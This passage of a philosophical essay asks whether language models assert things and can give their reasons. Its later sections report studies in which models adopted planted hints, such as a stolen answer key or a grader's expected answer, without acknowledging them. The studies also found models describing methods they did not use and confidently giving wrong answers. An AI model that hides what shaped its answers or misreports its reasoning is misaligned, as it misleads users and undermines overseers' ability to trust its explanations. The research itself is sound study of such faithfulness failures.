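We can learn less from these results about a speaker who has no answer. Maria could show her guest the inventory. In Marsili and Wiegmann's other stories, the speaker relies on the label on a bag of coffee, the car a friend has driven for years, or a concert listing in the newspaper. Each speaker has a justification and could also state it, so we can't tell whether the participants cared about having a justification or being able to state it. Hanna has no source to cite, and an experiment about her would have to separate the two.

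The experiments on retraction have a similar limit. In one, five-year-old John says that fish sticks are delicious, and twenty years later he no longer likes them. Participants disagreed with his sister's claim that he is required to take it back. In another, by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants thought it would be appropriate for Sally to take back her remark, even though they didn't think it had been false. When Kneer repeated the experiment and asked whether she was *required* to take it back, participants didn't think she was.

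Kneer and Marsili suggest that truth is the aim of assertion rather than a condition for permission to assert. If so, taking back a false claim is sensible but not required. This neither supports nor refutes the view that speakers must defend or retract whatever anyone challenges, because John's tastes have changed and George has new information, while a man has merely asked Ruth, "Why think that?"

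### "I just know it's wrong"

In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, in a study they never published in a journal. One of their stories was about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. An interviewer playing devil's advocate then rebutted their reasons, for example by bringing up the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding. Many students eventually said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. According to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), 20% of the students approved at the start and 32% at the end, so 68% still did not approve.

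Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. Royzman and colleagues doubted that the students had run out of reasons. They gave the story to 24 students and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable its reassurances were. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

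Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer went through the story's precautions, told the students it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again. None changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen agreed with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences.

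So the students had stopped giving reasons that they still held. They even withdrew some that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the siblings *could* have been harmed. Someone who condemns drunk driving needn't change her mind because a particular driver got home safely. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn those reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm could occur.

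In a third study, the researchers looked among 53 students for people who accepted that the siblings did no harm and also believed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had called the siblings' behaviour wrong. In follow-up interviews, one said that he had only been describing the usual norm, and two resolved the inconsistency by changing one of their answers, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

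This is a serious objection to Haidt's interviews, even though the samples were small. It is less clear that the students based their judgement on the harm they expected. Royzman and colleagues admit that people who already think something is wrong may infer that it must be harmful. They reply that a person who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to disapprove, whether the expectation or the disapproval came first. This shows that the students had reasons, but not that those reasons explain their verdict.

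Cillian McHugh has since found dumbfounding in larger samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that about half of Royzman's exclusions are mistaken, because his method credits people with reasons they don't rely on. McHugh's stricter tests brought that error rate below 10% and still found some dumbfounded people.

The 2023 studies were the first outside Western countries. Participants judged several stories, read three counterarguments to each, and then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only participants who chose the last answer counted as dumbfounded. Of 181 Indian participants, 49% chose it for at least one of four stories, and the rate for individual stories ranged from 11% to 26%. In a sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle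 East and North Africa, the rate for individual stories ranged from 9% to 19%.

Some people may have chosen "I can't think of a reason" to save effort, since anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it out. They would have learned this only after the first story. But 123 Chinese students judged just one story, about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a body due for disposal, and 38% of them chose that answer, so saving effort probably isn't the whole explanation. Dumbfounding is real but much less common than Haidt's figures suggested.

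Dumbfounding also isn't confined to taboos. Among Indian participants, the story that dumbfounded the most people was about a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and a reason against doing that is easy to find. A set of lecture notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, quotes Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund as saying that people became dumbfounded more often when they also had to do an attention task, although their judgements stayed the same. If a distraction can make people run out of reasons, then running out is a poor measure of how many reasons they have.

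McHugh and colleagues think that people become dumbfounded when they have learned to classify something as wrong without ever discussing why. Hanna learned about Canberra in a similar way, and in both cases we can ask whether the source is reliable. A child who learns capitals from atlases is likely to get them right, but whether a child who picks up a taboo from embarrassed adults is equally likely to be right is a moral question, which we can't answer by counting dumbfounded people.

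These studies also can't show whether people *ought* to have given up their judgements, since people can break a rule that does exist. Haidt's students seemed surprised and confused when they found no reasons, which suggests that they thought they should have some. McHugh's participants reported less discomfort. In India, average confusion was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 for each story, and confidence barely changed, although these averages include the many people who had reasons to give.

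### Explaining how a lock works

People do back down when they have overestimated what they can explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a lock, and then to explain in detail how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower, even though nobody had argued with them or told them anything new about the devices.

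McHugh and colleagues see a strong case for treating this as the same phenomenon as moral dumbfounding. In both, people expect to find an explanation and can't. But people who can't explain a lock lower their rating of how well they understand it, whereas dumbfounded people continue to think that the act is wrong. This difference makes sense because someone who says that she understands how a lock works implies that she could explain it, at least roughly, so her failure is direct evidence against what she said. If she had said only that turning the key locks the door, failing to explain the mechanism would give her no reason to doubt her claim.

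So a speaker can learn something from a bare challenge when her claim was partly about her own understanding. The doctor who diagnosed pneumonia may have made such a claim, but Hanna never claimed to understand why Canberra is the capital.

### Reasons for choices they didn't make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found that people will also give reasons when they shouldn't have any. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues 2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when their later reports were included.

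The rest usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some of their reasons can't have influenced the original choice, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman he was shown. A few reasons fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph wasn't smiling. Independent raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of real and false choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

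Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness, and they have also found it with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. Glue on the clipboard then lifted off a slip of paper, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter asked people to read these answers aloud and explain them. 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued coherently for it. People failed to notice nearly a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen the most extreme rating.

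People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer with 41 people and colour photographs, swapping eight of the 30 choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. In an unannounced memory test after the researchers had explained the trick, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at those photographs, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

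The evidence is weaker for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material. The 23 participants' pupils widened here too, but they later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. People are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces, so they may not have noticed many of these swaps. A computer error is also easier to suspect than a magic trick. Hall and colleagues had argued that people wouldn't notice a swap, hide it, and then act surprised when they learned about the trick. But in three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. So part of the original effect is probably deference, as it was when Royzman's students accepted that no harm had been done.

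It may not matter much to a listener whether the speaker has been fooled or is playing along, because either way she gives a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. If people sound as confident and specific when they invent reasons as when they report them, a listener can't use confidence or specificity to tell which they are doing.

This is awkward for Leite, who denies that people who give their reasons are reporting hidden causes. He can say that the man who praises the woman's dark hair must now stand by that as a reason for liking the photograph in his hand. But her dark hair can't be why he originally picked the photograph of a blonde. So even if Leite is right about what people commit themselves to when they give a reason, the reason may be a poor guide to what their judgement was based on beforehand.

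A stated reason can be useful even when it isn't how the speaker came to the belief, if others can check it. The experiments with photographs were about tastes, where almost any reason will do and nobody can check it. Ruth's reason for saying 23:40 is that the timetable lists it. Suppose she had really got the time from a friend and mentioned the timetable only because Paul asked. She would have misdescribed how she came to believe it, but Paul could still look at the timetable and find out when the train leaves. If she had replied, just as smoothly, that she has always had a good feel for trains, he would have learned very little.

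## Do language models make assertions?

While waiting for his train, Paul asks a chatbot when the station opened. The reply is 14 May 1868. He asks for the source, and the reply is that the chatbot can't identify one. Chatbots like this run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models generate text by making such predictions over and over.

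If a local historian had given Paul the date and then had nothing to cite, we could ask whether she should have said it and whether she must now take it back. Those questions assume that she asserted something. A cat that knocks a bishop onto the wrong square hasn't made an illegal chess move, because it isn't playing chess. Similarly, if the chatbot hasn't asserted anything, it has nothing to retract and can't have broken the knowledge norm, even if the station opened in 1871. In that case, someone else is responsible for the date, or nobody is.

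A chatbot's output looks like an assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that being informative is arguably part of what a chatbot is for, since people use chatbots largely because they are informative often enough. People also treat a chatbot's outputs differently depending on what it seems to be doing. They don't mind falsehoods in a short story they asked for, but they complain of "hallucination" when it presents a falsehood as fact. Chatbots also behave much as people are expected to behave after asserting something. They give reasons when asked, mostly avoid contradicting what they have just produced, and often withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported.

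### What a chatbot has to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert things only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are meant to fit the facts, and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The sanction condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. It resembles Peirce's view that a speaker stakes her reputation on what she asserts.

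A model that has only been pre-trained, the first stage of learning from text, fails the first condition. If it completes "The station opened on" with a date, the output's function is to be a likely continuation, whether or not it is true. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further for a particular purpose. Butlin and Viebahn accept that fine-tuning for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, support from outside sources), may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they think such a model still fails the second condition.

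Williams and Bayne explain why. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, people can sanction a speaker only if they track her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and human ratings of its answers can shape its behaviour during fine-tuning. But a low rating isn't bad for the chatbot. It would be bad only if the chatbot had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or care about something. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. Pressing the button doesn't sanction the thermometer, even though people are tracking its accuracy and their reports change how it behaves.

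Butlin and Viebahn's argument doesn't depend on how capable a chatbot is. Their examples include Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, which are now several years old, but a newer chatbot might get nearly every date right and still have nothing to lose when it gets one wrong.

The thermometer example shows that responding to complaints isn't enough for assertion. But as Williams and Bayne reply, a thermometer also can't explain or defend its readings, or switch between reporting and storytelling. If it had these abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing.

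A developer may lose customers if its chatbot is often wrong. In the conference talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) grants that users can abandon a bad model and developers can retrain it, but says that this gives only some semblance of accountability, and only in aggregate. It gives Paul a reason to expect the chatbot's dates to be right more often than not, but no one who must answer for this particular date.

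### Closing the tab

A different argument starts from what people owe each other in conversation. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect* for the listener.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
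5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

A speaker has discursive respect if she is disposed to take proper account of what her listener wants from the conversation and to act on it. For example, when the stranger with the suitcase asks Ruth about the last train, she tries to get the answer right *for him*.

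Almotahari supports the second premise mainly by arguing that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who is shown respect owes it in return, and anyone who benefits from it without returning it is freeloading. If Ruth walked off while Paul was mid-sentence, she would owe him an explanation or an apology. But if Paul closes the tab while a chatbot is answering him, he owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for Paul, because otherwise he would have owed it some. Some people do feel they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares this feeling to the discomfort players may feel about mistreating a virtual dog in a video game.

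The example of the tab is convincing about what Paul owes but less so about what the chatbot lacks. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no discursive respect because disrespect can't harm them, for instance by making them feel small. But a system that can't be harmed in this way could still be reliably disposed to give Paul what he needs. Almotahari would answer that this disposition isn't discursive respect, since discursive respect essentially calls for respect in return. That answer protects the second premise but makes the fifth harder to accept. Paul relies on Ruth because she tries to get things right for him, and it isn't clear why it should also matter that he could hurt her feelings.

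Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a narrow sense. He allows that young children make assertions in the everyday sense, although they may be unable to speak cooperatively. He also allows that people can gain knowledge from a language model, perhaps as animals do from one another's signals. So even if his argument succeeds, Paul may learn from the chatbot when the station opened.

### "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"

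Perhaps a speaker must also understand what assertion requires. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the belief version of Moore's paradox. They told 12 language models that someone called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense. They repeated this with 200 different claims. Overall, the models, like people, accepted these sentences more often than outright contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't") but less often than ordinary sentences.

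The models were reacting to more than odd wording. In another version, a teacher has asked Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed. Acceptance of the same words was higher in this version, by an average of 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning first and 40 points when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points with written reasoning and 15 points without it.

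Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by working out what a speaker must believe. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and had it rate how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings often conflicted. A model might rule out Robin's saying the paradoxical sentence in one situation, but still rate that situation as possible when told that Robin had said it. When the models reasoned first, this happened in 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family. Some models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences rather than deriving it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

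This seems right for the models tested, though larger ones may do better. The ratings also fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than the rule "assert only what your evidence supports". This is weaker evidence about norms, because the models were rating what Robin was *likely* to say, and people often say what they believe even when their evidence is against it.

All of these questions were about Robin's assertions, so the answers can't show whether the models make any of their own. A model could know the norms of assertion without asserting anything, just as someone can know the rules of chess without ever having played. But the results suggest that models partly grasp a norm of assertion, and this matters to Williams and Bayne's own view.

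### Who has to answer for 1868?

If Butlin and Viebahn or Almotahari are right, the chatbot has no duty to defend the date or retract it. It can still produce the words "I withdraw that", and Paul may usefully take them as a warning not to rely on the date. Other philosophers have tried to explain who, if anyone, has made a claim.

One proposal is that the company asserts things through the chatbot. Williams and Bayne trace this idea of *proxy assertion* to Philip Nickel, who imagines a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request even though his daughter makes it. By analogy, the company that runs Paul's chatbot has asserted that the station opened in 1868 and must defend the date or retract it. The company would struggle to defend the date, because probably nobody there has ever thought about the station, and an employee who looked it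 up would be finding a new source, not reporting the chatbot's. The company could retract the date by writing to Paul if it learned of the mistake.

The proposal works better when an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. If the railway had put a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its stations, Paul could reasonably expect the railway to check its records and correct the date.

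Williams and Bayne report a further objection to proxy assertion from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out a script, so the assertion belongs entirely to the person they speak for. Others choose their own words, but they then make assertions themselves about what that person thinks. A chatbot has no script for Paul's question, so it resembles the second kind of proxy and would have to meet the usual conditions for assertion. The proposal was supposed to avoid that requirement.

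Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), argues that responsibility for what a chatbot produces can't simply pass to its owner. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from the person who uses it. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology, because the contract was with Amazon. But suppose Alexa tells the customer that the sun is shining when it isn't. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon to that claim, because Amazon sold a product that has to learn from its mistakes and doesn't control each thing it produces. If the mistakes continued for months, Amazon would be responsible for selling a defective product, which is different from telling the customer something false.

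When a person tells someone something false, she owes that listener in particular a correction. Löhr finds nobody who owes one in the chatbot's case, and he calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He argues that the company needn't defend the date to Paul and that our present idea of responsibility doesn't cover the chatbot. He would prefer to broaden that idea to include chatbots, because he thinks we otherwise can't describe what they do.

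He is right that the duty doesn't pass to the company automatically, but a company can accept responsibility for things it doesn't control. An insurer can't predict or prevent a particular storm, yet it owes money to each policyholder whose roof blew off. A chatbot company could likewise promise its users to investigate any date they question and correct it if it's wrong. That promise would help Paul more than a broader idea of responsibility, because he could be told that the chatbot itself owes him a source and still not receive one.

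Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, because the systems have no intention to communicate and don't follow the conventions of a language. On this view, users make believe that a fictional character is speaking to them. They needn't be deluded, any more than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. They can also learn about the real world this way, as people learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot. In Paul's make-believe, someone has told him the station opened in 1868. If the system is reliable about such things, he may come to know that the station did open then.

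On this view, the character can retract the date within the fiction, just as Hamlet can apologise to Laertes, but nobody outside the fiction has taken anything back. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot's abilities with language and a calculator's. The objection is serious for the theory of meaning but matters less here, because a chatbot could differ greatly from a calculator and still owe Paul nothing.

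Williams and Bayne think chatbots make *proto-assertions*. A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "Zoo!" This is a borderline case of asserting that she went to the zoo, because children gradually acquire the abilities that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne think chatbots have some of these abilities in part. For example, researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that track whether a statement is true. By altering that activity, they made the models treat false statements as true, so these internal states work somewhat like beliefs. Chatbots also respond to correction, although they may have no interests that a sanction could harm.

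A proto-asserter has at most a limited duty to retract. If a toddler calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, an adult corrects her, but nobody thinks she has failed to meet a responsibility. Paul's chatbot can do part of what a retraction is for by withdrawing the date and not relying on it later in the conversation. It may add "Sorry, I was wrong", but *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing to apologise. It doesn't need them to retract, since Ruth could take back a claim without being sorry. Reflection may also be missing. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication and holds that chatbots adapt to what users type, but not by reflecting on the norms they act on.

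Williams and Bayne's view that language models make proto-assertions fits the mixed evidence better than a simple yes or no. That evidence includes the finding that models recognise Moore's paradox without working it out from the speaker's point of view. Green and Michel doubt that assertion comes in degrees. Even if it does, Williams and Bayne don't say which duties a proto-asserter has, so their view doesn't settle what Paul may demand.

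### Standards that don't depend on assertion

If Paul tells his sister that the station opened in 1868, he asserts it and becomes responsible for the claim. When he told her about the last train, he could refer her questions to Ruth. He can't refer questions about the date to the chatbot if it hasn't asserted anything, and it had no source to give him in the exchange on his phone. Schlangen worries that people who mistake a chatbot's outputs for assertions end up "holding the buck" when they don't expect to. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, similarly asks people who assert something publicly to stake some of their reputation on it. So Paul should look the date up before he repeats it, or tell his sister that it came from a chatbot and he hasn't checked it.

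Developers can also set standards for when a system may make a claim. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes one for AI systems in high-stakes areas, such as those that affect people's health, liberty or legal status. A system may affirm or deny a claim only if it can provide a "certificate" that other people can inspect and challenge, such as cited records together with a computation they can check. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical claim can be asserted only if someone has a construction that proves it.

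On this proposal, a high confidence score can contribute to a certificate but can't replace one, so it doesn't by itself entitle a system to give a definite answer. Jülich also argues that a system needs "Undetermined" as a third answer if it can't settle every question it was designed to handle. If such a system always had to answer yes or no, it would sometimes have to do so without a sound certificate.

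Schlangen objects to a simpler remedy, adding a source to every claim, because a chatbot's sources are as unreliable as its claims. This is a good reason not to trust a citation merely because it is there. But if Paul can open the cited record and read the date, he doesn't have to rely on the chatbot, just as he could check Ruth's claim against the timetable on the wall.

Jülich's rule wouldn't apply to Paul's idle question about the station, but it would if the opening date decided who owned the land under the tracks and a court was relying on the answer. The chatbot on Paul's phone had no source, so the rule would then have required it to return "Undetermined" instead of 14 May 1868. Its developer could build it to do so without first deciding whether it makes assertions, just as a manufacturer can design a thermometer to go blank when its sensor fails without believing that it would otherwise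 be lying.

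## Can a language model give the reasons for what it says?

When Ruth told Paul that the 23:40 train was in the timetable, she gave him evidence of when the train leaves, the source she got the time from, and an explanation of how she had arrived at her belief. If Paul asks a language model "How do you know?", he may get any one of these without the others. Suppose he asks the chatbot why he should believe that the station opened on 14 May 1868. It might reply that the line through the town opened that week, which would be evidence. It might name a county history, which would be the source only if the date really came from there. Or it might describe how it produced the answer, and that description could be false even if the date is right.

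### Recalling a date without its source

In pre-training, a model predicts words in an enormous number of texts. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the right word more likely. If a date appears in a county history, a railway magazine and forty websites, the program adjusts the weights in much the same direction each time, but it doesn't label the result with the names of those texts. The finished model can therefore complete "The station opened on" correctly without any record of the date's sources.

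The model may still name the right book. If many writers cite the county history for the station's date, the model can learn that too, but this is a separate fact, and the model can get it wrong even if it has the date right. Hanna once had a source for Canberra and forgot it, whereas the model never had a record of where it learned the date.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes some of the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how these patterns affect one another. When researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model activated a pattern for Dallas being in Texas and connected it to one for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows how the model got from two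 stored facts to its answer, but not where it got those facts.

The researchers also found that the model declines to answer by default. If a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" pattern suppresses the default and the model answers. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but when the researchers switched on the "known answer" patterns, it claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same mistake can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

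If Paul's chatbot works like this, "I recall it from my training" could report something real, as Hanna's "I just remember" does. But the chatbot would have to say so *because* it had recognised something, and even then it might have recognised only the town's name.

Outsiders may be able to trace the source of an answer better than the model can. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions methods that attribute an answer to training texts after the model has produced it. A developer could use such a method to find where the date probably came from, even if the chatbot couldn't tell Paul.

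### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own method for doing it. If so, it would give the same explanation whatever its internal method was.

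Some of the model's explanations match what it computed. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, so they may have missed it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

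### Hints that models don't mention

Tracing is slow, so most tests of faithful explanation only compare what a model writes with what it does. A researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint added, and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, acknowledged hints that had influenced them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so the detail in an explanation was not a sign of its honesty.

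Young's own study covers 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. For three of the hints, he told the model that a Stanford professor believed this answer, that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation, or that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer key. For the other three, he put the answer in the question's metadata, described it as what the automated grader expected, or moved it to the top of the list.

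In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and was not clearly higher for larger ones. It was 79% when the hint was a stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion and 36% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

These percentages depend a good deal on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement, and partly to possible changes in the model. When he classified the same answers by a different procedure, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%. A model may also sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge.

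Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87% of the time, compared with 29% for their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress what they recognised in their reasoning. A milder explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would not find out about the professor.

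*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

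### A good reason that isn't the real one

The school method is a false account of how Claude added 36 and 59, but it does prove that the sum is 95. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it by following the steps, even though the model reached it another way. People also invent explanations for their choices, as the experiments with swapped photographs suggest, and some of the reasons they invent may be good ones.

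A faithful account matters more when the listener can't check the reason himself. Young's study included graduate-level science questions, chosen because non-experts find them hard to guess. Since every hint pointed to a wrong answer, any argument for the hinted answer had a flaw somewhere, but most readers wouldn't have found it. The model deprived readers of a defeater by not mentioning that it was relying on a professor's opinion. If they had known, they could have asked who the professor was.

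If a model would have written an equally convincing argument for whatever answer the user suggested, the fact that it wrote one for this answer is no evidence that the answer is right. The reader can rely on the argument only as far as they can check it. If Paul says he has heard that the station opened in 1871 and the chatbot then explains why 1871 is right, he shouldn't count this as a second opinion unless the explanation includes something he can look up.

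### How often models guess

A model may have no good reason to offer because it never knew the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, to measure how often this happens. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without search or other tools.

Artificial Analysis (2025) defines its main measure, the hallucination rate, as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. This means that when Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise mostly declined,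 not that 59% of all its answers were false.

The October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) show how much models differ. The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Somebody who has just received an answer will also want to know how often the model is right when it gives one. We can work this out for three of the models. The firm reports how many questions the two Gemini models got right. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 48 on an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Combined with the 50% rate, this score implies that the model got about 65% of the questions right.

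| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |

So Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but it was also the most likely of the three to mislead someone who took its answers at face value. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, found the same pattern in the two most accurate models at the time, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%.

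The firm describes its measure as a tendency to guess, but not every wrong answer is a guess. A model trained on forty websites that give the same false date is mistaken in the same way as a person who believes Sydney is Australia's capital. The measure also misses lucky guesses, because it counts them as right answers. A model can state a guess, an error and a well-remembered fact in the same flat way, which makes it hard for a listener to tell them apart.

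### Looking it up

Many chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find, so Paul could ask his to look up the station. The page it cites is its source only if it took the date from there. If it recalled the date and then found a page that agrees, the page may still be good evidence. Paul can't easily tell which happened, but he can open the page and see whether it gives the date.

He should also ask where the page got the date. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that information does not become better justified just by coming through a tool. In their example, an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as calling other programs) asks a "risk expert" about a task. The expert is another language model, and it replies "High risk". The agent's software records this reply as an observation, as it would a result from a database, and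 the agent bases its recommendation on it. The agent is then treating another model's opinion as a fact, although neither model has looked at anything new.

They recommend that developers label each tool as one of three types. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, brings in information about the world. A *computation*, such as sorting, derives something from earlier observations by fixed rules. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces claims, which shouldn't count as observations however good the model is. Under this scheme, searching the railway's own records would add warrant to the date, but asking a second chatbot would not.

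The warning is sound, but observers and generators are harder to separate than this suggests. A web search observes what a page contains, and the page may be wrong. If a local history site took the date from a chatbot, the citation leads Paul back to a chatbot without his noticing. A database can also contain errors that somebody typed into it.

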